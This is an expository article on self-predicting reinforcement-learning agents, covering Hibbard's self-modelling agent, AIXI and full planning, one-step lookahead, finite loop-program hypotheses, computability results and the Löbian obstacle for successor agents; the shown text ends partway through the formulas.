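# Agents that choose actions with a learned model of their own future behaviour: one-step lookahead, finite computability and decision theory

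## How a planning agent treats its own future, and where that fails

A self-predicting agent is an artificial agent that chooses actions using a learned model of its own future behaviour. The idea comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies systems which learn from the consequences of their actions. In the abstract part of that theory, researchers define ideal agents by equations and work out how they would behave. Most agents in that literature plan instead of predicting themselves. To judge an action now, they work out the best action for the next step, then for the step after, and so on to the end. A self-predicting agent compares only the actions open to it now and relies on a learned prediction for everything later.

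Bill Hibbard proposed an agent of this kind in 2014 and 2015. His agent predicts its own success, while Self-AIXI, a design from 2023, predicts its own actions. Both keep most of the standard account of planning and change only what the agent assumes about its own later choices.

### Actions, histories and value

In the standard account, the agent sends an action at each time step and the environment returns an observation. For a cleaning robot, an action might be a motor command and an observation might be a camera image. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, uses a version of this setting with a finite set A of possible actions, a finite set O of possible observations and a finite number of time steps. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on. Hibbard writes h for a history, ha for h followed by an action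 a, and hao for ha followed by the resulting observation o.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, for every history, including histories that never happen.

The agent also needs a way to tell good histories from bad ones. Hibbard's setting uses a utility function u, which assigns each history a number between 0 and 1. Much of the literature instead uses rewards, where the environment sends a number with each observation and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. For most purposes here the difference is small, since a utility function can return the latest reward in the history.

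Later utilities usually count for less, because each is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a utility of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and a utility of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. The value of a history is the expected sum of discounted utilities from there on, meaning the average over possible futures, weighted by probability. The action value is the value of taking a particular action now and then following a given policy. Textbooks often write it as Q, and Hibbard writes it as v(ha).

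The agent needs an environment model to compute any such average. This model is a probability distribution over the next observation, given the history and the action just taken. Hibbard writes it as ρ(o | ha). In practice, the agent has to learn ρ from its history.

### Full planning

With these pieces in place, two equations define the planning agent. Hibbard takes them over from the work of Marcus Hutter:

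v(h) = u(h) + γ · maxₐ v(ha)

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

The first line gives the value of a history as its own utility plus the discounted value of the best action available there. The second gives the value of an action as the average value of the histories that could result, taken over every observation that might follow. Each line refers to the other, so the calculation runs forward through all possible futures to the last time step, then works out the values backward from there. This procedure is called full planning, and the agent takes the action with the highest v(ha).

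For example, suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can either stay or search. Staying always leads to a history with value 2. Searching is equally likely to lead to a history with value 5 or one with value 0. The action values are 2 for staying and 2.5 for searching, so the agent searches. If the present history has a utility of 0.3, its value is 0.3 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.55.

The lucky history's value of 5 already assumes a choice. Suppose that history has a utility of 0.5 and offers two further actions, with action values of 5 and 1. Full planning takes the better one and gets 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. If the agent would in fact take the worse one, the lucky history would be worth only 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, searching would be worth 0.7, and staying would be the right decision. The max in the first equation rules out the worse choice by definition, at every history in the tree.

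Full planning takes a lot of computation. With 4 actions and 10 observations, each step can go 40 ways, and twenty steps can go about 10³² ways. Hibbard notes that an agent can compute the two equations in principle, but that this "can require impossibly great computing resources". Real planners therefore approximate them, for instance by looking only a few steps ahead or by sampling some branches of the tree.

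### AIXI

The best-known full planner is AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. It does not start out with a model of its particular environment. It starts with all the environments that a computer program could simulate, and gives each program q a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. A program of 10 bits thus begins with about a thousand times the weight of one of 20 bits. As the history grows, AIXI drops every program whose output disagrees with it. What remains is a mixture, a weighted average of many hypotheses with weights that follow Bayes' rule, and AIXI plans over that mixture. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the whole agent into one line:

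aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The brackets after each max or sum show what it ranges over. At step k the agent picks the action aₖ with the highest expected total of the rewards r from then until its life ends at step m. The last sum runs over the programs that fit the history and the imagined future. The alternating maxima and sums are the same recursion as before, written out in full and without the discount. Hutter describes it as a tree search through the agent's entire life "up to its death".

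Nobody can run AIXI. Hutter describes it as limit-computable, which means that a procedure can keep issuing guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but without any signal that they have settled. For example, to find out whether a program ever halts, we can run it and guess "no" until it halts, then switch to "yes". The guess changes at most once, but while it is "no" we can't tell whether it is final. Hibbard's two equations are finitely computable if the environment model is, meaning that a procedure that is certain to stop will produce their values exactly, however long it takes. Hutter regards AIXI more as a definition of ideal behaviour than as an algorithm, but he points to a scaled-down approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, that learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. That program also searches a tree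 of its own future actions, so the question of what such a search assumes applies to it as well as to the ideal agent.

### What the recursion takes for granted

The recursion takes a max over actions at every later step. The resulting value is a good forecast only if the agent can still act at those steps, with every action in A available, and its body carries out the action it picks. The agent must also still be the same maximiser. The recursion accounts for the observations the agent will have gained by then, because the environment model conditions on the longer history, but it doesn't account for changes in how well the agent computes or in what it wants.

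For some agents this is harmless. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of open problems in the theory of rational action, gives the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Nothing in the game can change him, so he can treat himself as "an unchanging indivisible atom" and put all his effort into working out the game. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is made of the same material as the rest of it, so events in the world, including her own actions, can change how she thinks.

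The survey places AIXI with Alexei, and calls such agents dualistic. AIXI is separate from its environment in its hypotheses as well as its wiring, because it considers only computable environments and is not itself computable. None of its hypotheses therefore describes AIXI. Hutter himself raised the matter in 2012, suggesting that self-awareness, in a technical sense, might require only that an agent have and use a model of itself, including aspects of its own algorithm. He asked whether AIXI has such a model and uses it, but did not answer.

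### Self-models and one-step lookahead

A self-model is a learned predictor of the agent's own later actions, or of the values it will obtain. Suppose the agent has one that gives a probability π(a | h) for each action it might take in history h. It can then put a forecast of its behaviour where the recursion had a maximum:

v(h) = u(h) + γ · Σₐ π(a | h) · v(ha)

The second equation is unchanged. The value of a later history is now an average over the actions the agent will probably take there. An agent can also skip this calculation and learn v(ha) directly from past outcomes, which is Hibbard's approach.

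Either way, the agent still maximises at the present step, and only there, by comparing the available actions and taking the one with the highest predicted value. This is called one-step lookahead because the agent chooses only its next action, though its predictions can reach arbitrarily far into the future.

Using a self-model can seem worse than full planning, because a poor self-model can make the agent miss a good opportunity. In the example above, full planning found the action worth 5 in the lucky history. A self-model that gave equal odds to the good and the bad action would have valued that history at 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2. Searching would then be worth 1.6 and the agent would stay, which is a mistake if it really would have chosen well. The argument for using a self-model rests on cases where the maximum is the wrong forecast.

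### An action that disables later choice

Daniel Dewey describes a very simple case of this in a forum post, *World-models containing self-models*. His system does model-based reinforcement learning. It learns a model that predicts the next state of the world and the reward from the current state and an action. It then builds a tree of possible action sequences and follows the path with the highest predicted reward. It works in episodes, with a reset after each. One action gives a moderately large reward but forces the system to take a null action (do nothing) for the rest of the episode.

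Dewey argues that the system never learns about this side effect, however much reward it loses. The model learns where the bad action leads, and then gets a lot of practice predicting what the null action does. But it doesn't learn that the bad action causes the null action, because it takes the action as an input and never has to predict which action comes next. The tree search still treats every action as available at every step.

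The post has no numbers, but it is easy to build a five-step example without discounting. "Work" gives a reward of 1. "Grab" gives a reward of 2.5 and locks the actuators, so whatever the agent selects afterwards, its body does nothing and the reward is 0. The observed state does not include the lock, and the log records the actions that the body carried out.

After many episodes, the learned model correctly predicts a reward of 1 for working, 2.5 for grabbing and 0 for doing nothing. The tree search combines these predictions and finds that the best plan is to grab five times, for a total of 12.5, compared with 11 for working first and then grabbing four times. So the agent grabs at once and receives 2.5, but it cannot make the other four grabs in its plan and gets nothing for the remaining four steps. Working throughout would have given it 5. The agent does the same in the next episode,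 and more data will not help, because the model's predictions were already correct and the error is in the plan.

Dewey's remedy is to learn a second model that predicts the next state from the current one, without taking an action as input. To predict well, this model has to learn whatever the system tends to do. The agent then uses the first model for the action it is considering and the second for all later steps.

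Here is how that plays out in the five-step case, with a deliberately crude self-model. It includes the lock, so it predicts no further pay after a grab. While the actuators are free, it predicts work or grab with equal chance. With one step left, the predicted value is the average of 1 and 2.5, which is 1.75. With two steps left, there is an even chance of a grab, worth 2.5 and nothing more, and an even chance of work, worth 1 plus the 1.75 still to come. That averages to 2.625. The same calculation gives 3.0625 for three steps and about 3.28 for four. One-step lookahead now compares the two actions at each step:

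| Steps left | Work now | Grab now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 + 3.28 = 4.28 | 2.5 | work |
| 4 | 1 + 3.06 = 4.06 | 2.5 | work |
| 3 | 1 + 2.625 = 3.625 | 2.5 | work |
| 2 | 1 + 1.75 = 2.75 | 2.5 | work |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5 | grab |

The agent works four times and grabs on the last step, when it has no later reward to lose. It earns 6.5, the most any policy can earn, even though its self-model is badly wrong in treating its actions as coin tosses.

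This result is partly luck, because the comparison with two steps left is close, 2.75 against 2.5, and depends on the predicted chance of a grab at the final step. If the self-model predicted a chance below one third, for example by predicting work every time, grabbing would look better with two steps left and the agent would end up with 5.5. That would still beat the full planner by a wide margin, but it would not be optimal.

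If the self-model keeps learning from the successful agent, it eventually predicts that the agent will work until the last step and then grab. The predicted values with one to four steps left become 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and the value of working at the start becomes exactly 6.5. A tree search with the lock in its model would produce the same values. Dewey observes more generally that once a system has a good enough model of itself, following that model forward amounts to a tree search.

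The remedy works only if the self-model has some input that differs between locked and unlocked. If the lock is invisible, a second model that reads only the observed state can only average over the two conditions. It then predicts the same future after either action, and the agent again prefers grabbing, by 2.5 to 1. Reading the whole history solves this, because the history includes the earlier grab.

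A planner can sometimes manage without a self-model. Suppose that the log records the actions the agent selected, regardless of what its body then did, and that the environment model reads whole histories. The data will then include many cases of "grab, then work, pay 0". The lock becomes an ordinary fact about the environment, and the full recursion also returns 6.5. AIXI, which conditions on entire histories, could learn the lock in this form. It could not do so if the lock affected the agent's choices, so that after a grab the agent only ever selected the null action. Every history with a grab would then continue with null actions, and the data would not contradict the prediction that working would still have paid 1. That prediction might be true, but it would be useless because the agent is not going to work.

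Dewey thought the fix was simple and the practical problem small, though he said he was by no means sure. People who replied to his post pressed him on how much computation such a self-model would need.

### An upgrade the agent cannot simulate

The lock causes trouble by taking something away from the agent. Gaining computing power also causes trouble, and this case led Hibbard to self-models.

An agent that computes the recursion exactly forecasts that it will take the best action at every later step, with or without better hardware. It therefore expects no better decisions from a faster processor, and won't buy one if it costs anything. This is correct for an exact planner, whose decisions can't be improved. Hutter judges that a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain would probably improve itself because this helps to increase reward. That reasoning works for a bigger battery or a stronger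 arm, but not for the brain, because its later decisions are already optimal in the formula.

Real agents only approximate the recursion, so they can gain from more computing power. Hibbard argues that such an agent should be able to predict that increasing its resources will increase its future utility, but that it cannot do so by planning. To evaluate the upgrade that way, it would have to work out what the upgraded agent would do, and it cannot use its present resources to compute what it would compute with greater ones. With the earlier figure of 40 possibilities per step, an agent that looks three steps ahead examines 64,000 branches per decision, while one that looks six steps ahead examines about 4 billion. Predicting a single decision of its upgraded self would therefore take the agent 64,000 times as much work as making one of its current decisions. It could do this work slowly,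 but Hibbard points out that the environment would not pause in the meantime.

The agent can predict the result without predicting the decisions. Hibbard illustrates this with chess. D. R. Ferreira, whom he cites, found an approximate relationship between how many moves ahead a chess program searches and its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Someone who knows this relationship can estimate how strong a deeper-searching program will be before anyone builds it, without knowing any of the moves it would play.

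Benja Fallenstein described the general version of the idea in an email to Hibbard that appears in Hibbard's *self modeling and motivated value selection* (2015). Suppose an agent's average score rises significantly every time it upgrades its hardware. A probabilistic model far too small to simulate the world, or the actual agent within it, might still capture that regularity and predict a higher score if the agent buys more hardware. Hibbard agreed in his reply that this was one of the problems his framework was meant to address.

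The argument seems right, but it depends on there being a regularity to find. An agent that has never been upgraded has no record of its own upgrades to learn from. Hibbard answers that a learner which favours short explanations will use the same explanation for its own improvements and for those of other agents it observes, and so can learn from their experience. That is plausible for a tenth upgrade of a familiar type, but it is a weaker basis for predicting a change unlike any the agent has seen in itself or others.

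### Damage to the agent

Damage can act like the lock by cutting the agent off from its actuators. It can also leave the agent free to act but make it worse at choosing, which is the case the recursion fits least well.

Suppose a robot can reach its workplace through a cool corridor or a hot room. Once there, it works for ten steps, and at each step it can take an action worth 1 point or one worth 0. The hot room is quicker and adds 3 points, but the heat damages the robot's processor, so it then picks between the two actions at random. Full planning assumes the robot will take the better action at every step on either route, so it predicts 10 points for the corridor and 13 for the hot room. The robot therefore takes the hot room and gets 3 + 5 = 8 points on average. A self-model that had learned how the robot behaves after overheating would predict 10 points for the corridor and 8 for the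 hot room, so the robot would take the corridor.

Full planning would go wrong here even with a perfect environment model. The better action still yields 1 after the damage, but the planner is wrong about who will be choosing then. *Embedded Agency* describes the general condition, in which agents must reason about themselves as physical systems whose parts can change and can work against each other.

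Designers can partly fix this through the reward. Hutter suggests that his AIXI robot's reward might depend partly on its battery level and the condition of its body parts, as well as on a teacher's praise or punishment. Such a robot would avoid heat if heat lowered its reward. But somebody has to set the penalty as a substitute for the real loss. In the example, a penalty of 2 points for overheating would leave the hot room looking better, at 11 against 10. A penalty of 6 would make the robot reject a shortcut worth 5.5 extra points, even though that gain exceeds the loss from the damage. A self-model would supply the actual loss, which is 5 points over ten steps and less if fewer steps remain.

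It can only do so if the agent has data on what damage does to it. Dewey's system can collect this data easily because each episode ends with a reset, so it can observe the aftermath of the lock many times. An agent that is never reset can learn from damage that it survives with its memory intact. It has no experience of its own of damage that destroys it, so it has to predict the effects from lesser damage or from what it has seen happen to other machines.

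## Choosing hypotheses that can be computed in finite time

A learning agent needs a set of hypotheses to choose from, whether it is learning about its environment or itself. AIXI's set contains every environment that a program could simulate, which is why nobody can run AIXI. Hibbard instead used only programs that always stop, so an agent can choose a hypothesis in finite time, though doing so takes an enormous amount of computation. He also argued, much less convincingly, that keeping everything finite removes a well-known logical problem for agents that build their own successors.

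### Why no procedure can compute AIXI

AIXI's hypotheses are programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. To weigh a hypothesis, AIXI has to know what the program will output next. Some programs run forever without any further output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can always tell which programs do this. AIXI therefore cannot always tell whether a program that has output nothing for a long time will eventually produce the right observation.

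The effect is easiest to see in Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method, which involves no actions. It gives each sequence x a weight M(x), the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs whose output begins with x. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes how to approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight once it has printed x. This total can only rise, but a prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so it can rise or fall. Suppose the totals so far are 0.010 for x and 0.008 for x followed by a 1, which makes the predicted chance of a 1 equal to 0.8. If a slow program then prints x followed by a 0 and adds another 0.010 to the total for x, the prediction drops to 0.4. The predictions are limit-computable, but a later approximation may be worse than an earlier one (*Solomonoff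 induction*, 2026).

No procedure can compute these predictions exactly. If one could, a program could call it at every step and print a symbol whose predicted probability was one half or less. After t symbols, the weight M of the printed sequence would be at most 2^(−t). But the program has some length, say 100 bits, so it contributes 2^(−100) to that weight for as long as it keeps printing. After 101 symbols, the weight would have to be both at most 2^(−101) and at least 2^(−100), which is a contradiction.

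Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, apply the same argument to the whole agent. If a procedure could compute AIXI's choices, a program could use it to simulate an environment that gives no reward while the agent makes those choices, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent does anything else. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from continuing to make the computed choices. But this environment is one of AIXI's hypotheses, with a fixed weight, so the expected value of deviating never falls below that weight. AIXI would therefore eventually deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the procedure computes its choices.

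AIXI is also harder to approximate than Hutter suggested when he described it as limit-computable. Researchers rank uncomputable problems by the oracle a program would need to solve them. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program halts, and a program that uses one could solve every limit-computable problem. Problems one level up need a stronger oracle, which also determines whether programs that use a halting oracle halt.

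Ties are one reason AIXI is hard to compute. If two actions have exactly the same value, no finite amount of checking their approximate values can show that they are equal. Hutter's original definition of value over an infinite future is another reason, because it counts only the rewards in futures that never end. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter recover limit-computability by defining value recursively, which counts all rewards, and by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), reaches the same conclusions.

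| Quantity or agent | How hard it is to compute |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff's weight M(x) | rising lower bounds only |
| Solomonoff's prediction of the next symbol | limit-computable |
| AIXI with recursive values, within ε of the best | limit-computable |
| AIXI with recursive values, exactly the best | at most one level higher |
| AIXI with Hutter's original values, within ε of the best | one level higher, for some universal machines |
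| An agent within ε of the best in one known, computable environment | finitely computable |

As the last row shows, AIXI cannot be computed in finite time because of its set of hypotheses. Planning over an infinite future is manageable, because the agent can stop looking ahead once discounting has made the remaining rewards too small to matter.

### Programs that always stop

Hibbard's replacement starts from physics. Seth Lloyd calculated that the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits of information. In 2014 Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, concluded that agents have no need for hypotheses with unlimited memory. He models environments with finite stochastic loop programs instead. These are ordinary computer programs under a few restrictions:

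- Every array has a fixed size.
- No function may call itself.
- The number of repetitions of a loop is settled before the loop starts.

The programs may also draw truly random numbers. Anyone can work out how much memory such a program needs before running it, and it always produces its next observation. There are infinitely many of these programs because they can be of any length, but each one is finite.

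A program with n bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states, so a designer could also describe the same environment with a table of the probabilities of moving between states. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, prefers programs because a table cannot express a rule that holds in many states. With 20 bits of memory, the table would have to cover about a million states one by one. A program can contain the rule once and reuse it, so searching for short programs is a way of searching for general laws.

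This set of hypotheses cannot include an environment that always does the opposite of what the agent predicts, which is the trick that defeats AIXI. Such an environment would have to repeat the agent's whole search for a hypothesis. That search needs more memory as the history grows, but a loop program can never use more memory than it started with. For the same reason, the agent's own full calculation is not among its hypotheses, which matters when it has to model itself.

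### Scoring programs and ending the search

As in AIXI, each program q gets a prior weight of 2^(−|q|), where |q| is its length in bits. Let P(h | q) be the probability that q produces the observations in history h, given the actions in h. By Bayes' rule, the most probable program given h is the one that maximizes P(h | q) × 2^(−|q|). Hibbard calls this program λ(h) and uses it alone as the environment model.

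He illustrates the calculation with two actions, a and b, two observations, 0 and 1, and the history (a, 1, a, 0, b, 1). Let q be a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, whatever the actions. The observations in the history are 1, 0 and 1, so P(h | q) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128.

Suppose q is 20 bits long. Its score is then 0.128 × 2^(−20). Since no probability exceeds 1, no program can score more than its own prior weight, and each extra bit of length doubles the probability that a rival needs in order to win:

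| Length of the rival | Probability it must give the history |
|---|---|
| 19 bits | more than 0.064 |
| 20 bits | more than 0.128 |
| 21 bits | more than 0.256 |
| 22 bits | more than 0.512 |
| 23 bits | more than 1.024, which is impossible |

So no program of 23 bits or more can have the best score. There are fewer than 8.4 million shorter bit strings, and every valid program among them stops, so the agent can score them all and choose the best. The same length limit would apply to Turing machine programs, but the agent could wait forever for a score because some of those programs never stop.

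Hibbard also gives an example with a hidden state. His program q′ has two internal states, and two state sequences could have led to the same history. One has probability 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.024 and the other 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2, so P(h | q′) = 0.224. The program q′ explains the data better than q does, but three observations are little evidence. If q′ were even one bit longer than q, P(h | q′) would have to be 0.256 to make up for the extra length, so q would be chosen instead.

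According to Hibbard's Proposition 4.1, an agent can compute λ(h) in finite time for every finite history h. To start the search, the agent needs one program whose score it knows, and it can always use a trivial program that lists the observations and prints them in order. This program produces the observations with probability 1, so if it is n bits long, its score is 2^(−n), and no program longer than n bits can score higher.

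However, the list grows with the history, and Hibbard acknowledges that the search time grows exponentially with the history's length. For 1,000 one-bit observations, the list must include programs of up to at least about 1,000 bits, which makes some 10³⁰¹ candidates. Finding a good program early lowers this length limit, but the search remains too long if the environment is noisy. In the example, even the correct 20-bit program loses about 0.72 bits of score per observation because it cannot predict the random draws. After 1,000 observations its score is typically near 2^(−742), so programs of up to 742 bits remain candidates. A correct 20-bit program would keep the limit at 20 bits only in a fully predictable environment.

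### Whether the search finds the right program

Suppose a loop program q generates the history. Another program q′ may still score higher by chance, but Hibbard shows that the probability of this is at most 2^(|q|−|q′|), however long the history is. If q′ is 10 bits longer than q, for example, the probability is at most 1 in 1,024. Because the prior weights of all programs sum to at most 1, the probability that at least one very long program outscores q is also small. This gives Proposition 4.2, which states that for any ε > 0 there is a finite set of programs such that the highest-scoring program lies outside it with probability less than ε.

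Proposition 4.3 addresses the rivals that remain inside the set. The probability that a particular rival wins converges to zero if some statistic of the history separates it from the true program. The statistic's average must converge to different values under the true program and the rival, and its spread must shrink to zero under both.

For example, suppose the true program produces a 1 with probability 0.8 and a rival program of the same length does so with probability 0.7. The statistic is the share of 1s. After 10,000 observations, its standard deviation is about 0.004 under the true program and 0.0046 under the rival, so the midpoint of 0.75 is more than ten standard deviations from either mean. Hibbard's inequality then limits the probability that the rival is chosen over the true program to at most 2%, and the actual probability is far smaller.

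Hibbard uses the frequencies of short stretches of history as his statistics. Each frequency settles to a single value if the environment, wherever it starts, ends up in the same set of states and keeps revisiting them. If the true program and the candidates all have this property, the selected candidate eventually behaves very similarly to the true program, though it may be a different program.

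The condition excludes an environment that can get permanently stuck in one of two ways. It allows a robot that can break for good in only one way, but the proposition is then of little use, because in the long run every frequency comes from the broken state. Two programs that disagree only about what happens before the robot breaks would have the same frequencies. Hibbard's averages also give equal weight to every possible sequence of actions, as if the agent chose at random. An agent that maximises utility does not choose at random, and it may never try the action that would show its model is wrong.

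Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, had already proved a stronger result about prediction. Minimum description length (MDL) selects the model that gives the shortest description of the model and the data together, and Hibbard's score is another form of this principle. Hutter shows that if the true model is in a countable set of models, the selected model's predictions converge to the true ones. This result needs no condition about revisiting states, and it applies to loop programs because they form a countable set. A wrong program can therefore keep being selected forever only if it predicts what actually happens about as well as the true one does, though the worry about untried actions remains.

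Hibbard considers replacing the single program with a mixture like AIXI's, but sets the mixture aside because it requires a sum over infinitely many programs. An agent can only approximate that sum, though to any precision. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, found that a single best model also converges, but with exponentially worse error bounds than a mixture. The bound for a mixture grows in proportion to the length of the true program, while the bound for a single model grows in proportion to 2 to the power of that length. For a 20-bit program, these quantities are 20 and about a million. These are worst cases, but Poland and Hutter show that they can occur even when every model is a biased coin. Hibbard seems to have chosen a single program for simplicity, since his agent can approximate the mixture in finite time.

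### The Löbian obstacle

Some researchers want an agent to act only on proofs, which is a stricter requirement than making good predictions. In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied agents that take an action only if they can prove that it achieves their goal. One possible action is to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule.

Because the parent doesn't yet know what the successor's future proofs will be, it needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action will achieve the goal, the action really will. If both agents reason in the same theory T, the parent must show within T that whatever T proves is true.

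Löb's theorem implies that no consistent theory T that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. By the theorem, T proves φ whenever it proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". If T could prove that everything it proves is true, it would prove "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". It would therefore prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

The Löbian obstacle, as Hibbard describes it, is that a parent agent can approve only a successor that reasons in a weaker theory, and that successor can approve only one that reasons in a still weaker theory. This decline is not quite inevitable. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed infinite sequences of agents in which each can justify the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

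### Hibbard's finite logic

Hibbard replies that agents don't need arithmetic with infinitely many numbers. If the universe has finitely many states, there are finitely many histories, policies and agent programs to reason about. A statement about all of them is then a long, finite list of statements, one for each.

For example, suppose the only numbers are 0, 1 and 2, and counting goes back to 0 after 2. We can check the statement "for every x there is a y such that x + y = 0" by replacing "for every x" with three cases joined by "and", and "there is a y" with three cases joined by "or". This leaves nine sums to check. The statement is true because 0 + 0, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 all equal 0.

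The same procedure can determine whether any statement about a finite domain is true, so the theory is decidable, consistent and complete. Hibbard argues that a parent reasoning about its successor in such a theory can never reach a contradiction. He adds that the theory cannot express its own consistency in the sense that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem requires, because doing so would require a statement about infinitely many proofs.

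The mathematics is correct, but a procedure that is certain to stop may still take far too long. Each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of rows in a truth table. At one bit per row, a universe of 10¹²⁰ bits could hold the table for at most 398 variables. That many variables can describe less than 50 bytes of memory, so the table would not fit even for a very small successor, let alone for the universe that contains it. Checking the rows one at a time saves space, but a computer checking a billion rows per second since the Big Bang would have finished the table for only 88 variables.

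Hibbard acknowledges that an agent may lack the resources for the full procedure and may have to search for ordinary step-by-step proofs, some of which it will never find. He regards these as practical problems, "quite different" from Gödel's, and says he found no analogue of Gödel's theorems for finite domains.

Similar results exist for proofs of limited length. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) surveys results about the statement "T has no proof of a contradiction of length n or less". Harvey Friedman showed that the length of a proof of this statement within T must grow at least as fast as some small power of n. His argument adapts Gödel's, using a sentence that amounts to "I have no proof of length n or less". For many standard theories, a proof of polynomial length (at most some fixed power of n) is enough. So an agent could show that a successor using the same theory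 won't derive a contradiction within a million symbols, and the proof might be short enough to be practical. Pudlák conjectures that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the corresponding statements about a sufficiently stronger theory. Proving that conjecture would also show that P ≠ NP.

Löb's theorem also has a bounded version, which Critch (2016) proved in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed. Neither result refutes Hibbard directly, because both concern theories that include arithmetic and limit only the proofs or the reasoner. But they show that finite resources alone are not enough to remove the obstacle. Hibbard's argument also needs a finite domain, and the method that makes the theory of that domain decidable requires more computation than any agent can perform.

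### Checking a successor by running it

A parent could simulate its successor for a fixed number of steps and avoid general claims about proofs. No direct reply to Hibbard seems to have been published, but Moser, Frolov and colleagues analyse this kind of check in *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026). They ask whether an automatic checker can approve all genuine improvements to an agent and nothing else.

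Without limits on running time, no checker can correctly judge whether every candidate program performs well. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself, then performs badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it. If each candidate has a time limit and the number of candidates is fixed, a checker can run them all and correctly judge how each performs within that limit. The counterexample then fails because the checker takes longer than any candidate is allowed to run, so a candidate that runs the checker runs out of time.

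This supports Hibbard's view that limits remove the paradox, but the checker has to do more computation than what it checks. A parent considering a faster successor lacks the computation to simulate it, which is the problem that led Hibbard to self-models.

A time limit can also hide a loss of ability. Moser and colleagues describe an agent that at first solves every task, but too slowly for the limit. Each update speeds up one of the slow tasks and makes the agent unable to solve another. With ten tasks and five updates, the score within the time limit rises from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve at all falls from 10 to 5. The checker measures only the score within the limit, so it correctly approves every update by that measure. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger time limit.

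Other researchers have instead changed how the agent reasons. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they include sentences that refer to themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time.

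Hibbard's self-modelling agent also reasons with probabilities. It predicts how well things will go after an upgrade and never has to prove that a successor is sound, so it does not need the finite logic. Hibbard doubts that proofs would offer much more security, since any proof about the real world rests on assumptions about which environments are likely and whether the agent's memory is reliable. His agent does need a loop program that fits its history, and that history must include some record of how well its past actions turned out.

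## Learning values from the past and choosing the next action

Hibbard's self-modelling agent keeps a record of how well things went after each of its past actions, and learns to predict the next entry. Before every action, the agent goes through five steps:

1. For each past step, add up the discounted utilities from then until now, and divide by 1 − γⁿ, where n is the number of steps in the sum.
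2. Round the result and write it into the history next to that step's observation, as if the agent had observed it.
3. Find the most probable program for this enlarged history.
4. For each action open now, use that program to predict the value that will go into the record.
5. Take the action with the highest expected value.

### The formulas

In his 2015 paper, Hibbard gives this formula for the value recorded for a past step i, when the current step is t:

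ovₜ(i) = discrete( [Σ(i ≤ j ≤ t) γ^(j−i) · u(hⱼ)] / (1 − γ^(t−i+1)) )

Here hⱼ is the history up to step j, and the steps from i to t form a window that always ends at the present. The function "discrete" rounds the result to a number in a finite set R, so that a loop program can output it.

Dividing by 1 − γⁿ makes windows of different lengths comparable. If every utility were c, the discounted sum over n steps would be c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), and the division would turn this into c/(1 − γ), the sum over infinitely many steps. In general, a recorded value is a weighted average of the utilities in its window, divided by 1 − γ.

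For example, suppose γ = 0.5 and the first three utilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. After the third step the record looks like this:

| Step | Discounted sum | Divisor | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.857 |
| 2 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 0.75 | 1.467 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |

The value for step 3 is the highest possible, but it is based on a single utility. The agent recalculates the whole record at every step, so if the fourth utility is 0, the value for step 3 falls to 1.0/0.75 = 1.333.

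Let h′ₜ be the enlarged history, in which each observation oᵢ has become the pair (oᵢ, ovₜ(i)). The remaining steps are then:

q = λ(h′ₜ) = the program that maximises P(h′ₜ | q) · 2^(−|q|)

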